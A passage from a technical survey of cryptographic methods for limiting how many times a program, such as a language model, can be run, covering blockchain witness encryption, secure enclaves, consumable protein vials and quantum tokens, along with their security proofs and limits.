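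The construction uses a proof-of-stake blockchain, in which people who hold more coins have a better chance of adding the next block, and each person signs the blocks they add. Bob can't produce a long alternative version of the blockchain signed by people who hold most of the coins. The method doesn't seem to work with puzzle-based blockchains, where he could compute an alternative in private given enough time.

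The security proof makes several assumptions:

- Honest participants hold enough of the coins, and enough of them stay online.
- They delete their old signing keys after spending the coins. Otherwise Bob might obtain those keys and sign an alternative history.
- The witness encryption is "extractable", meaning that anyone who can open a message must actually have a solution.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. *Achieving Blockchain-Secured Cryptographic Primitives from Signature-Based Witness Encryption* (Stambler, 2025) reports that nobody knows how to build extractable witness encryption in the standard model, which excludes idealised components. Indistinguishability obfuscation could replace it, but would be highly inefficient.

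Stambler builds a one-time memory from more specialised forms of witness encryption, in which opening a secret depends on a blockchain's next block. In the abstract (IACR, 2025), he calls the construction impractical, partly because the blockchain's participants would have to sign a summary of its state one bit at a time.

Goyal and Goyal also extend their method to k-time programs that charge for each run. The customer sends coins to the owner over the blockchain and can then run the program once, even if the owner has gone offline. Each run still needs its own garbled copy of the program.

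### When Bob has to be online

If Bob uses a ledger or blockchain to keep the count, he needs a connection for every run. He can't use the model on a ship without internet access or inside an isolated network, and he has to wait for the ledger to publish his commitment. The public record also shows how many runs he has made and when, although it hides his inputs. If the ledger shuts down, he can't use his remaining runs.

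If Bob will be online anyway, the owner could keep the count on an ordinary server, as in MLCapsule's version with signed hashes. Signing a short hash takes far less computing than running the model. The owner could also end Bob's access early by refusing to sign, which may be an advantage or a drawback depending on what they agreed. A ledger makes more sense if Bob has paid in advance and doesn't want to depend on the owner staying in business.

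### When the enclave fails

Counters and ledgers help only if the enclave itself is secure, and researchers have broken into enclaves many times. Hanzlik and colleagues built their prototype on SGX even though they believed an attack published in 2018 had made that generation of SGX useless. They argued that their design would work on any secure enclave. Abdollahi and colleagues cite serious attacks on TrustZone, Arm's older system for phones.

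Physical attacks matter most for k-time programs. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three such attacks (WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail), which require access to a server's memory hardware. Together they defeated protections in Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. WireTap and TEE.fail exposed attestation keys, so an attacker could make ordinary software look like a genuine enclave. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

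That may be a reasonable position for a cloud company with locked data centres, but it leaves a k-time program without protection from a capable user. If Bob has an attestation key, he can sign the report in step 3 himself, and the owner then sends the weights to a program that doesn't count runs. The owner could insist that the machine stay in a data centre run by someone both sides trust, but then Bob no longer holds the program himself.

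Performance tests don't show whether an enclave is secure. Asad and Grunseid assume the protection works, Wang and colleagues ran their tests with the Secure Boot security feature switched off, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels. Chrapek and colleagues point out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory. They write that Nvidia's next generation does, with an overhead they could not measure.

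### How much the owner has to trust

A one-time memory only has to check one bit and release one of two keys, whereas an enclave has to protect the whole model while it runs, along with the software that runs it. With TDX, that software includes a complete operating system. In remarks quoted by the technology site Fanatical Futurist (2023), Green argued that a complex general-purpose processor, such as one with SGX, would give attackers many more places to look for weaknesses.

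A broken enclave also does more damage than a faulty one-time memory, which only gives Bob extra runs of one garbled copy. Breaking the enclave gives him the model's weights, so he can run the model without limit, change it or publish it, and the owner cannot restore the cap.

The owner could reduce this risk by using the enclave only to release wire labels, as Zhao and colleagues did in the garbled version of their genetic test. The enclave would then never hold the weights in readable form while the model runs, and it would have very little code to protect. But Bob would have to evaluate a garbled model, which would slow him down much more than the few percent he loses when the enclave runs the model itself.

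## Protein samples that are consumed when read

In 2022, Almashaqbeh and colleagues, a team of cryptographers and biologists, proposed using a vial of protein as a one-time memory. The recipient can't copy the protein, and reading it destroys it. The team used such vials to design a "(1,n)-time program", a relaxed one-time program that an honest user can run once and a better-equipped attacker can run up to n times. Building one also requires an obfuscated program, and nobody seems to have done it.

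### Writing and reading a vial

Most researchers who store data in molecules use DNA, but anyone can copy even a trace of DNA and read it as often as they like. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 natural kinds, and a laboratory can make short chains with any sequence it chooses. But no one knows how to copy a small sample of a protein whose sequence is unknown. Francis Crick proposed in the 1950s that information cannot pass from a protein to another protein or back into DNA. Almashaqbeh and colleagues point out that neither evolution nor biologists have found a way around this.

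The main way to read an unknown protein is mass spectrometry, which breaks the protein into fragments and measures them. It needs a fairly large, pure sample and destroys all of it.

To store a message, the owner does the following:

1. The owner translates the message into a sequence of amino acids and makes many copies of that short chain, or peptide.
2. Each copy gets a header, a tag of fewer than ten amino acids that one particular antibody recognises.
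3. The owner mixes these peptides with a large quantity of decoys, which have the same length, mass and composition but different sequences and headers.
4. Bob receives the vial and, separately, the sequence of the header.

Bob uses the header to choose an antibody. He adds the antibody to the vial, where it binds to the message peptides, and washes everything else away. According to Tirmazi and Tran's *An Introduction to Protein Cryptography* (2025), the owner also builds in a cleavage site so that Bob can cut off the header. He then sequences the purified peptide and translates it back into the message.

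If Bob skips the antibody, the decoys obscure the reading. If he guesses the wrong antibody, he uses up material and learns nothing. The owner supplies only enough protein for one reading with ordinary equipment, but an attacker with a better spectrometer needs less for each reading. The number n is how many readings such an attacker can get.

Once Bob has read a message, he knows its sequence and could make more of the same protein. That doesn't help him, because he still can't copy the messages he hasn't read.

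### The consumable token

Almashaqbeh and colleagues replace the vial in their proofs with an idealised device called a consumable token, which contains v keys and v messages. Each key retrieves one message. An honest user can try one key, while an attacker can try n, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results.

A wrong key normally retrieves nothing, but an antibody sometimes binds to a header that resembles the one it targets. The model therefore gives each key a list of close keys, each of which has some chance of working. Over all n attempts, these chances add up to at most γ, which may be small but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

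The right antibody can also fail, so the owner sends several vials with the same message and treats them as one token. The value of n then has to include every reading an attacker could get from all the vials.

Real vials could store only a few short messages. In 2021, a group at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University reported in *Data storage using peptide sequences* storing a text file in 40 peptides and a recording of *Silent Night* in 511. Each peptide had 18 amino acids, which can encode at most 78 bits. Almashaqbeh and colleagues would split a longer message across several vials.

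### Why a second reading breaks garbling

The 2008 construction works with consumable tokens if n is 1 and v is 2, because each token then works as a one-time memory. It fails completely if n is 2, because an attacker can read every vial twice and get both labels for every input wire.

An obfuscated program, unlike the garbled circuit it replaces, remains secure when Bob runs it on many inputs, but he can still combine what he reads from different vials. Suppose the input is a ten-digit number, and each digit has its own vial containing a secret string for each possible value. If Bob reads two strings from every vial, he has two choices for each digit and can run the program on 1,024 inputs. With a hundred digits, he could run it on more than 10^30.

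### One secret string for each input

The construction is easiest to follow for a program with so few possible inputs that one vial can cover them all:

1. The owner picks a random secret string for each input and stores all the strings in one vial, each under its own key. Bob may know all the keys.
2. The owner gives Bob an obfuscated program that contains f and the full list of strings. It returns f(x) only if it receives the string for x.
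3. Bob chooses an input, reads the matching string from the vial and enters it into the program.

Bob can copy the obfuscated program and run it as often as he likes, but it only works on inputs whose strings he has. An attacker who reads n strings can run the program on n inputs.

This simple version assumes ideal obfuscation. The full construction needs only indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far from practical.

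### Spreading an input over several vials

Most programs have far too many inputs for one vial, so Almashaqbeh and colleagues use several. An error-correcting code determines which string Bob needs from each vial and prevents him from freely combining parts of different inputs.

Suppose each vial holds five strings, numbered 0 to 4. The input is a pair of numbers (a, b), each also from 0 to 4, so there are 25 possible inputs. The owner supplies four vials. To run the program on (a, b), Bob needs the strings numbered a, a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b, where the arithmetic is modulo 5 (after 4 comes 0 again). For example:

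| Input (a, b) | Vial 1 | Vial 2 | Vial 3 | Vial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The obfuscated program receives the input and four strings. It works out which strings belong to that input and checks all four.

Suppose an attacker can read each vial twice and collects the strings in the first two rows. He can combine these eight strings in 16 ways. For example, he might take string 0 from the first vial and string 2 from the second. Only the input (0, 2) starts with those strings, and it needs string 4 from the third vial, which he doesn't have. The only two of the 16 combinations that work are the two rows he collected.

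He can't do better by choosing different strings. The strings from any two vials determine a and b, so two different inputs can share a string in at most one vial. He has only two strings from each vial, so to run three inputs, in every vial at least two of the inputs would have to share a string. Three inputs make only three pairs, so this can happen in at most three vials, and he would be missing a string for the fourth.

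The full construction uses Reed–Solomon codes to extend this pattern to longer inputs. If the input has d symbols, two different inputs can share strings in at most d − 1 vials. By the same argument, (d − 1) · n(n + 1)/2 + 1 vials are always enough to limit an attacker to n inputs.

Almashaqbeh and colleagues give a lower requirement of n(d − 1) + 1 vials, which would be three in the example. That doesn't appear to be enough. With only the first three vials, an attacker could read strings 0 and 2 from the first, 0 and 1 from the second, and 0 and 2 from the third. He could then run three inputs:

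| Input (a, b) | Vial 1 | Vial 2 | Vial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These inputs need strings 0, 3 and 4 from the fourth vial, so two readings are no longer enough. The idea still works, but the owner needs more vials than the published condition suggests.

### The cost of a long input

The security proof requires the vials to hold more data. As in the 2008 construction, the simulator must give the attacker secret strings before it is clear which inputs he will complete. Almashaqbeh and colleagues solve this by giving every string extra space, which normally holds an encrypted dummy value. In the proof, the simulator waits until a string completes an input, requests f(x), and hides the answer in that string's extra space. The obfuscated program finds the hidden answer and outputs it.

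One string can complete several inputs at once, so each string needs enough extra space for n inputs and their results. An honest user never benefits from this space, but the owner still has to store it as protein.

If n is 2, one arrangement that works for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, or 16,000 bits, has 4,000 vials with 4,096 strings in each. That is about 16 million strings for a single run. If the answer can be 8,000 bits long, each string needs at least 48,000 bits of extra space, which would take more than 600 peptides of the length used in 2021. Bob would also have to purify and sequence a sample from each of the 4,000 vials. A better code might reduce these figures, but vials that can hold only a few short messages are far too small for a language model.

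The owner also has to split each secret string over several vials to reduce the chance that a similar key works, and has to obfuscate the whole program. Almashaqbeh and colleagues suggest using reusable garbling, which stays secure over many inputs but needs a secret key to encode each one. The owner would then have to obfuscate only the smaller program that encodes the inputs.

### A vault with a limited number of guesses

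The team's other application is a password-protected vault, which needs no obfuscation. The owner stores a message in a vial and derives the header from a password. Anyone who knows the password can work out which antibody to use, while an attacker gets n guesses.

The problem is again that a similar key may work. The usual remedy is to split the message over several vials, so that an attacker would need a lucky guess for every vial. But if all the headers come from the same password, the attacker can test different passwords on each vial. With ten vials and five readings per vial, that gives about 50 guesses instead of five.

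Almashaqbeh and colleagues prevent this by chaining the vials. Each vial also contains a random string that Bob needs to work out the next header. An attacker who hasn't opened the first vial can't use the second to test passwords. For a four-digit PIN, his chance of guessing correctly goes back to about 5 in 10,000, plus the much smaller chance that wrong keys open all ten vials.

### Uses that need a limit of exactly one

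Some uses of one-time programs are unsafe if an attacker can run the program n times instead of once. Almashaqbeh and Chatterjee, in *Unclonable Cryptography* (2023), give the example of electronic money, where an attacker could spend the same coin n times. An attacker could also sign n messages with a program meant to sign only one.

An attacker can also divide a vial's contents among several people and give each a copy of the obfuscated program. They can then run it at the same time in different places, although the total number of inputs is still limited.

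The gap may be acceptable for a model sold by the run if the owner allows for it in the price. An owner who supplies 100 separate (1,n)-time programs gives an honest customer 100 runs and an attacker up to 100n. The owner therefore needs an estimate of n that is reliable even for equipment that doesn't exist yet, because an attacker can store the vials and wait for a better spectrometer.

Almashaqbeh and Chatterjee think closing the gap would require a major advance in biology. Closing it would also provide oblivious transfer without interaction, which is impossible in the standard model of cryptography.

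### Evidence from the laboratory

Assuming ideal tokens, Almashaqbeh and colleagues prove that the vault is secure, and that the (1,n)-time program is secure if one-way functions and a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation exist. They also prove that a token is secure in a mathematical model of the biology. The claim that a real vial behaves like an ideal token is a conjecture.

They left practical quantities, such as how much protein and how many decoys to use, to experiments in a follow-up paper, which doesn't seem to have come out by October 2026. In slides from 2024, Almashaqbeh and colleagues presented no measurements and still listed closing the gap between 1 and n as future work. In January 2025, Tirmazi and Tran described realising protein cryptography experimentally as an open problem. One online commenter, who noted that releasing AI models was a proposed use of k-time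 programs, was not convinced by the polymer idea but gave no reason.

The PolyU group has since tested some of the components. *Data storage and retrieval with unnatural proteins expressed via E. coli* (2026) reports that the group stored data in artificial proteins made by bacteria, using a template modelled on collagen, a very stable natural protein, and recovered all of it with mass spectrometry. PolyU's *Data explosion in AI era* (2026) reports that the method costs a tenth as much as the earlier peptide method and has 30 times the storage density. The researchers also tagged proteins carrying secret messages and showed that only the right binding compound could retrieve them. The Analytical Scientist's *Mass Spec Roundup* (2026) calls the system an early-stage proof of concept.

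This supports the idea of using a tag and an antibody as a lock and key. But PolyU was trying to make data last, and did not claim in its announcement to limit the number of readings. Making proteins in bacteria also creates a new secret to protect, since anyone who obtains the DNA the bacteria use can make more of the protein.

The PolyU group could read mixtures of proteins that carried several sets of data, which may even count against the 2022 proposal. A vial with many decoys should be much harder to read, but an attacker could try adding several antibodies at once and sequencing everything they bind to. He could also save the liquid he washes away after the first reading, which should still contain the other messages. The model assumes that each reading retrieves one message and uses up part of the vial, so a convincing experiment would have to rule out both methods.

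New ways of reading proteins could raise n as well. In *Protein barcoding and next-generation protein sequencing*, Chinnaraj, Huang and colleagues present a benchtop alternative to mass spectrometry for identifying short protein tags. They work for Quantum-Si, which makes protein sequencing equipment, and cite the cost and limited availability of mass spectrometry as reasons to replace it. If a new method could read whole messages from smaller samples, an attacker could get more readings from vials that the owner had already delivered. Almashaqbeh and Chatterjee warn that a method that didn't destroy the protein would remove the limit.

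## Quantum tokens that allow one evaluation

Copying an unknown quantum state is impossible in principle, whereas copying an unknown protein is only beyond known methods. An owner could therefore try to store a one-time program in a quantum state. This fails if the program always gives the same answer to the same input, because Bob can undo each run and start again. The approach can work if the answers are random enough, and two Google researchers have proposed it for generative AI models. Even then, Bob can sometimes read the predictable part of an answer without using up his run.

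### Copying, measuring and undoing

A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be 0, 1 or a weighted combination of both, called a superposition. No procedure can turn one copy of an unknown superposition into two.

Measuring a qubit produces an ordinary bit and usually changes the qubit. Bob can measure in the standard basis, which distinguishes 0 from 1, or in the Hadamard basis, which distinguishes + from −, two different superpositions with equal parts of 0 and 1. If the qubit is +, a Hadamard measurement always gives + and leaves the qubit unchanged, but a standard measurement gives 0 or 1 at random and destroys the + state.

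In general, a measurement changes nothing if only one result is possible. Bob can also run a quantum computation backwards to return all the qubits to their original state, as long as he hasn't disturbed it by measuring.

### The rewinding attack

Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012), in *Quantum one-time programs*, showed that quantum states alone cannot protect a deterministic program, meaning one whose answer depends only on the input. Suppose Bob receives a quantum state that lets him compute f once. He can do the following:

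1. He loads his first input next to the program state and runs the program without measuring anything. Some of the qubits now hold the answer.
2. He measures only those qubits. Only one answer was possible, so the measurement changes nothing.
3. He writes down the answer and runs the computation backwards. The program state is now exactly as he received it.
4. He loads his second input and starts again.

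Occasional mistakes in the program hardly help the owner limit how often it can be run. If an answer is right with probability 1 − ε, reading it shifts the probability of any later result by at most √ε. With one error in a million, the shift is at most 0.001 per run, or 0.1 after 100 runs. As with ordinary software, stronger encryption doesn't help either.

The one exception is a function that a single answer reveals completely, which Broadbent and colleagues call unlockable. An example is the function that flips the bits of its input according to a secret string. The owner can publish the string, because one permitted run would reveal it anyway.

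The proof that no other deterministic function works is short. One possible attacker just outputs the program state. The definition then requires a simulator that can produce an indistinguishable state after a single query to f. This simulated state must also compute f on any input, since otherwise a test could tell the two apart. A single query is therefore enough to learn how to compute f everywhere, which makes f unlockable.

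One-time memories remove the problem, because Bob can't run such a device backwards. Broadbent and colleagues proved that one-time memories holding two bits each are enough to protect any program, even one that runs on a quantum computer and takes quantum data as input. The owner encodes the secret data so that any tampering can be detected, and Bob computes on it without decoding it. Some steps require an exchange of ordinary messages with someone who knows the secret key. The owner puts their side of this exchange into a classical one-time program, which releases the final decryption key only if Bob's messages are consistent with an honest run. The proof needs no computational assumptions, but it assumes that the owner is honest.

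### Programs that answer at random

Reading an answer does disturb the program if many answers were possible. A randomised program computes f(x; r), where x is the input and r is a random string. The program has to choose r itself, because if Bob could choose both x and r, the answer would be fixed again and he could rewind.

Shalev Ben-David and Or Sattath had used this to design quantum tokens that each let the holder sign one message of their choice. These tokens are unrelated to the text tokens that a language model reads and writes. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2025) and independent work by Gupte and colleagues extended the idea to randomised programs in general. In both constructions, which are almost identical, Bob uses a quantum token to sign his input, and an obfuscated program returns an output only for signed inputs.

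The signature scheme is easiest to follow for a one-bit input. The owner picks a secret set A of bit strings such that the XOR of any two strings in A is also in A. For example, A could consist of 0000, 1010, 0110 and 1100. A second set, A⊥, contains every string that shares an even number of 1s with each string in A. In this example, A⊥ consists of 0000, 1110, 0001 and 1111.

The token consists of four qubits in an equal superposition of the strings in A. Bob can use it in one of two ways:

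- To sign the input 0, he measures every qubit in the standard basis and gets a random string from A.
- To sign the input 1, he measures every qubit in the Hadamard basis and gets a random string from A⊥.

The string 0000 belongs to both sets, so the program rejects it. (With a realistic number of qubits, Bob would almost never get it.)

Suppose Bob signs 0 and gets 0110. His qubits now hold only that string. If he measures them in the Hadamard basis, he gets any of the 16 possible strings with equal probability, and only three of them are valid signatures for 1. With 256 qubits, his chance falls from 3 in 16 to about 1 in 2^128. Bob can do better with a quantum search if he can test strings in superposition for whether they are valid signatures for 1, but he needs roughly 10^18 tests for a 1% chance of finding one. The owner can make this search slower by using more qubits.

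For longer inputs, the owner supplies a separate set of qubits for each bit. The obfuscated program takes an input x and a signature z, and does three things:

1. It checks that z is a valid signature for x, and rejects the input if not.
2. It hashes x and z together to get the random string r.
3. It outputs f(x; r).

The signature z has to go into the hash. If r depended only on x, every valid signature would lead to the same answer. Bob could run the program on all the signatures in superposition, read the answer without disturbing them, and rewind. When r also depends on z, different signatures usually lead to different answers, so reading the answer also singles out a signature and uses up the token.

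Bob also must not be able to get two signatures for the same input, since each would give him a new answer to the same prompt. An earlier version of Gunn and Movassagh's paper didn't require this, and they credit an anonymous reviewer with spotting the error.

### What the owner and Bob need

An honest Bob needs a quantum memory and a way to measure qubits, but he can run the model on an ordinary computer. Gunn and Movassagh emphasise that the token's size does not depend on the program, so the same token would work for a pocket calculator or a large generative model. They suggest that the scheme could be a useful early demonstration of quantum hardware, because the owner can start with a small token and add qubits for more security.

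The token grows with the length of the input. At 256 qubits per bit, a 16,000-bit prompt needs about 4.1 million qubits. The owner could probably reduce this to 65,536 by having Bob sign a 256-bit hash of the prompt. Bob would have to protect all these qubits from errors until he used them, because in the basic scheme a single flipped bit almost always makes a signature invalid.

Sending qubits requires a quantum connection. An owner with only ordinary computers can instead use a variant of the signature scheme to guide Bob's quantum computer through preparing a single-use token. Gunn and Movassagh consider this protocol too complex for near-term devices.

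The larger obstacle is that the obfuscated program contains the whole model, and nobody can obfuscate a program of that size in practice. The security proof also treats the obfuscated program as a perfect black box that Bob can query in superposition, an assumption called the classical oracle model.

### How random the answers have to be

The relevant measure of randomness is min-entropy, written τ. If the most likely answer has probability p, then τ is −log2 p. An answer made up of 128 fair coin flips has a min-entropy of 128 bits.

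Gunn and Movassagh's main lemma is that reading a sufficiently random answer has practically the same effect as measuring the input and signature that produced it. They state that an attacker who makes q queries can distinguish the two with an advantage of at most about q³·2^−τ. So if Bob could get two different answers, he could measure the inputs and signatures behind them to get two valid signatures, which the token rules out.

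For τ = 128 and about a billion queries (2^30), the bound is 2^90 · 2^−128 = 2^−38, or about 1 in 275 billion. The proof appears to support only the square root of this, 2^−19, or about 1 in 500,000. Reaching 2^−38 would require the answer to have 166 bits of min-entropy. The weaker bound doesn't affect the general theorem, but it would matter to an owner choosing real parameters.

Language models often produce fairly predictable text. Suppose an answer has 50 text tokens, and the model's most likely choice at each step has a probability of 0.8. The most likely answer then has a probability of 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000, so τ is only about 16. The bound gives no guarantee once an attacker has made about 40 queries.

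| Answer | Min-entropy | Stated bound for 2^30 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 128 fair coin flips | 128 bits | 2^−38 |
| 400 text tokens, most likely choice 0.8 each | About 129 bits | About 2^−39 |
| 50 text tokens, most likely choice 0.8 each | About 16 bits | No guarantee |
| "Yes" or "no" with equal probability | 1 bit | No guarantee |
| Any answer from greedy decoding | 0 bits | No guarantee |

Bob may be unable to break the scheme even though the theorem gives no guarantee for the 50-token answer. If he reads the whole answer, he will usually disturb the program a lot. But the theorem doesn't justify the owner's relying on that.

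A model that uses greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it is deterministic and the rewinding attack works in full. Many owners could avoid this by requiring the model to sample its answers, but they can't control the prompts. The theorem requires the output to have enough min-entropy for every possible input, and Bob can ask "What is 7 times 8? Reply with the number only." If the model reliably answers 56, he can read the answer, rewind, and ask something else. The same applies to any classifier or test with a nearly certain result, such as the genetic test that Zhao and colleagues ran on a PC.

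### Reading only part of an answer

The owner can't fix this by adding 128 random bits to the end of every answer. That would satisfy the min-entropy condition, but Bob could still measure only the part of the answer he wants and then run the program backwards.

Gupte and colleagues constructed a function for which this attack reveals everything. Every answer has two halves, and the second half always looks random. The first half depends on the input:

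- On the input 0, it is a secret string a.
- On the input a, it is the secret key k that generates the random-looking halves.
- On any other input, it is 0.

Bob runs the program on 0, reads only the first half of the answer and learns a. He rewinds, runs the program on a and learns k. He can now compute the whole function himself. Someone with a single ordinary query could not do this, because they would need the first answer to know what to ask next.

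This doesn't contradict Gunn and Movassagh's theorem. In their definition, the attacker submits an input, a referee measures the complete answer, and the attacker wins if it then gets a second, different answer from the same token. An attacker who learns something from part of an answer and rewinds does not win under this definition. Gunn and Movassagh write that they don't expect their definition to be final.

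Bob could apply the same trick to a language model with a prompt such as "Answer yes or no, then write a long poem." The complete answer has high min-entropy, but the first word may be almost certain. Even if the most likely first word has a probability of only 0.8, he can read the first word and restore the program at least 64% of the time.

To do any of this, he would need a quantum computer large and reliable enough to run the entire obfuscated model in superposition, which an honest user does not need. For the foreseeable future, this difference may protect a language model better than the min-entropy condition does, though an owner who relied on it would be betting that quantum hardware will advance slowly.

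### Counting only the runs that Bob learns from

The original definition of a one-time program gives the simulator exactly one query to f. Gupte and colleagues explain why a quantum program can't meet this standard even if its answers are random. An attacker can pass the unused program to a tester who can also query f. The tester runs the program on some input, checks in superposition whether the answer is right, and reads only the result of the check. The check always passes, so the tester can rewind the program and check another input. A simulator with one query can't produce anything that passes all these checks unless one query reveals the whole function.

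They therefore let the simulator make any number of queries, as long as only one is effective, meaning that the simulator has really learned its result. The simulator queries f through an interface that works as follows:

1. For each input x, the interface stores a random string r in a superposition of all its possible values.
2. When the simulator queries x, the interface uses this superposition to compute f(x; r).
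3. If the simulator reads the answer, the superposition narrows to the values of r that fit it. If the simulator undoes the query, the superposition returns to its full range.
4. The interface refuses a query on a different input to the extent that an earlier superposition is still narrowed.

A one-time program has single-effective-query security if a simulator with this interface can reproduce whatever an attacker gets from the program. Gupte and colleagues proved that their construction achieves this for every randomised function in the classical oracle model.

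This definition is weaker than it sounds. For a deterministic function, reading the answer doesn't narrow the quantum state, so the interface allows unlimited queries, and a program that reveals the function completely still satisfies the definition. The definition also permits the attack on the two-part function above. It guarantees only that Bob can do no more than query the interface, so the owner still has to work out how much those queries reveal about a particular function. The answer is reassuring for truly random functions, but nobody seems to have worked it out for a language model.

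Real code can leak more than the interface allows. Gupte and colleagues describe a contrived function that encrypts its input with fresh randomness, except that on one secret input a it encrypts another secret, b. Bob also receives a homomorphic encryption of a and an obfuscated program that releases all the secret keys if he gives it a doubly encrypted b. He can run his one-time program on the encrypted a without seeing a, and the result is the doubly encrypted b. Someone limited to queries would not find a. Under standard assumptions, this shows that no method can protect every function with high-entropy answers when Bob receives actual code instead of access to a black box.

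For some cryptographic tasks, such as signing a single message on someone's behalf, they replace the black box with indistinguishability obfuscation and still prove security. Their signing method works with a broad class of existing signature schemes, so the public can keep using the verification keys it already has.

### The limits of any quantum compiler

In *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs*, Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a compiler could turn any function into a best-possible one-time program, meaning one that reveals no more than any other one-time program of similar size for the same function. They proved that no efficient compiler can do this for all randomised functions, assuming that certain problems are hard for quantum computers. For example, it is enough to assume this of learning with errors, the problem behind most lattice cryptography.

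The proof uses a function with a one-bit input. The function returns a random sample from one program on input 0 and from another on input 1.

If the two programs produce the same distribution, the owner can draw one sample in advance and send Bob a program that always returns it. Bob gets a correctly distributed answer for either input and learns nothing else, so a best-possible compiler would have to hide just as much. If the distributions hardly overlap, the answer reveals which input Bob chose, so no fixed sample can work for both inputs.

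To distinguish these cases, a tester runs the compiled program on a superposition of 0 and 1, copies the answer, runs the program backwards and checks whether the superposition has survived. The check passes if the distributions are the same and fails about half the time if they are far apart. A best-possible compiler would therefore make it fast to tell whether two sampling programs produce the same distribution, a problem researchers believe is hard even for quantum computers.

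Gupte and colleagues then restricted the comparison to testable programs, which come with a procedure for recognising their unused quantum state. The signature-based constructions are easy to make testable because the obfuscated program already reveals whether a signature is valid. Single-effective-query security is the best that testable programs can achieve. The 2026 paper also extends this security to programs that process quantum data, again in the classical oracle model. Achieving the best possible result with real code would require a new form of obfuscation, which nobody has built, for quantum programs that change with use.

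Even with the best testable program, Bob can go through a long list of inputs, estimate how often a chosen bit of the answer is 0 for each one, and restore the program after every estimate. This doesn't let him sign two messages, because he learns only statistics about the signatures. But with a language model, he could use one quantum token to estimate the probability of a "yes" for thousands of prompts. The token would limit how many long, random answers he can collect, but not how much he can learn about which answers the model tends to give. As with rewinding, he would need a large quantum computer.

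### One-time memories made from qubits

A quantum version of the one-time memory would avoid the need for random answers, because the owner could combine it with a garbled circuit, as in the 2008 construction, to protect deterministic programs too. But the result of Broadbent and colleagues rules this out if Bob can perform any quantum computation, so every such proposal assumes limits on what he can do.

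In 2014 and 2015, Yi-Kai Liu designed one-time memories from "isolated" qubits, which Bob can measure one at a time but can't entangle with one another. Other researchers assume that Bob can store only a few qubits, or that his qubits lose their state quickly. Under the second assumption, even honest users may have to run the program soon after receiving it.

Stambler (2026), in *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*, tries to avoid that deadline. To store two messages, the owner does the following:

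1. The owner prepares many small groups of qubits. Each group stores a random secret, in the standard basis for some groups and in the Hadamard basis for the rest.
2. The owner makes two small obfuscated programs. One releases the key to the first message if it receives the correct hashes of all the standard-basis secrets. The other releases the key to the second message for the Hadamard-basis secrets.
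3. Bob chooses a message and measures every qubit in the matching basis. He hashes the results and enters them into the program for that message.

He doesn't need to know which groups use which basis, because the program ignores the wrong ones. The obfuscated programs only check whether certain values match, so methods much simpler than general-purpose obfuscation are enough. The qubits don't have to be entangled either.

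The security argument starts from a limit on measurement. If Bob can read a group of m qubits in one basis with an error rate of ε, his chance of guessing a secret stored in the other basis is at most 2^−m plus about 4·ε^(1/4). To keep the second term below 1%, ε has to be below about 4 in 100 billion. The limit is loose, and Stambler thinks a better analysis may tighten it.

Stambler's proof covers attackers who only feed ordinary, measured values into the hash function. It also relies on a conjecture that the small obfuscated programs remain secure when Bob holds related quantum information. With a full quantum computer, Bob could compute the hashes in superposition, read the key, rewind and then get the other message. Stambler wants to prevent this by chaining many hash functions, so that Bob's qubits can't stay in superposition through the whole calculation. He conjectures that this works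 against attackers who can run only a limited number of quantum steps between measurements, and leaves the full proof to future work.

These memories would still take many qubits. A memory with 128 groups of 128 qubits uses 16,384 qubits, and a 16,000-bit prompt needs 16,000 memories, or about 262 million qubits. For a model with 7 billion weights, the owner would also have to supply tens of terabytes of garbled model for each text token.

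### Experiments with single photons

Physicists have demonstrated a simpler kind of quantum one-time program that sometimes gives the wrong answer. In *Quantum advantage for probabilistic one-time programs*, Roehsner, Kettlewell and colleagues (2017) encoded the gates of a small circuit in the polarisation of single photons. The wiring between the gates is public, but the owner keeps the type of each gate secret.

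The owner encodes a gate with one input bit in one photon. Bob measures the photon in the standard basis if his input is 0 and in the Hadamard basis if it is 1 to get the gate's output. For a NOT gate, the photon should give 1 in the standard basis and 0 in the Hadamard basis. No state does both with certainty, so the owner uses one halfway between the two ideal states, which gives the right output about 85% of the time for either input.

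A gate with k input bits can give the correct output with probability ½(1 + 2^(−k/2)), which is 75% for two bits and less than 52% for ten. The experiment tested all 16 possible two-input gates, using two or three photons for each, and the results agreed well with the predicted 75%.

These errors build up quickly in a circuit. If every mistake flips the final result, a chain of ten two-input gates is right only 50.05% of the time. The owner can send extra copies of each photon state to make the gates more reliable, but Bob can use the copies to learn more about the gates.

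Roehsner and colleagues demonstrated two applications. One compares two people's wealth without revealing the amounts. They tested it with four-bit numbers, and it worked best when the numbers differed in their most significant bit. The other lets Bob sign one message for the owner, and the errors matter much less in this application. For each bit of the message's hash, Bob gets 300 one-input gates and must produce enough correct outputs to pass a threshold. He can expect about 256 correct outputs per bit if he signs one message. If he tries to sign a second message with the same photons, he averages only about 225 for each bit where the two hashes differ. With more photons, Bob would almost always pass if he signed one message and almost always fail if he tried to sign two.

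The equipment took 1.4 seconds per photon on average, mainly because only about 4% of attempts ended with a detected photon. At that speed, signing a 256-bit hash would take about 30 hours.

Gupte and colleagues (2024) point out that this experiment and a follow-up lack a formal definition of security. The schemes also seem to assume that Bob measures the photons step by step, instead of storing them all and running one large quantum computation on them. In the 2017 experiment, an honest Bob had to measure each photon when it arrived, and the owner then told him whether to flip the result, so he couldn't put the program aside and choose his input later.

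## Quantum programs that can be run k times

To allow 100 runs with the tokens described so far, the owner has to prepare 100 of them. Separate tokens also don't prevent forking, in which Bob saves a copy of a conversation with a language model and uses two tokens to continue it in different directions.

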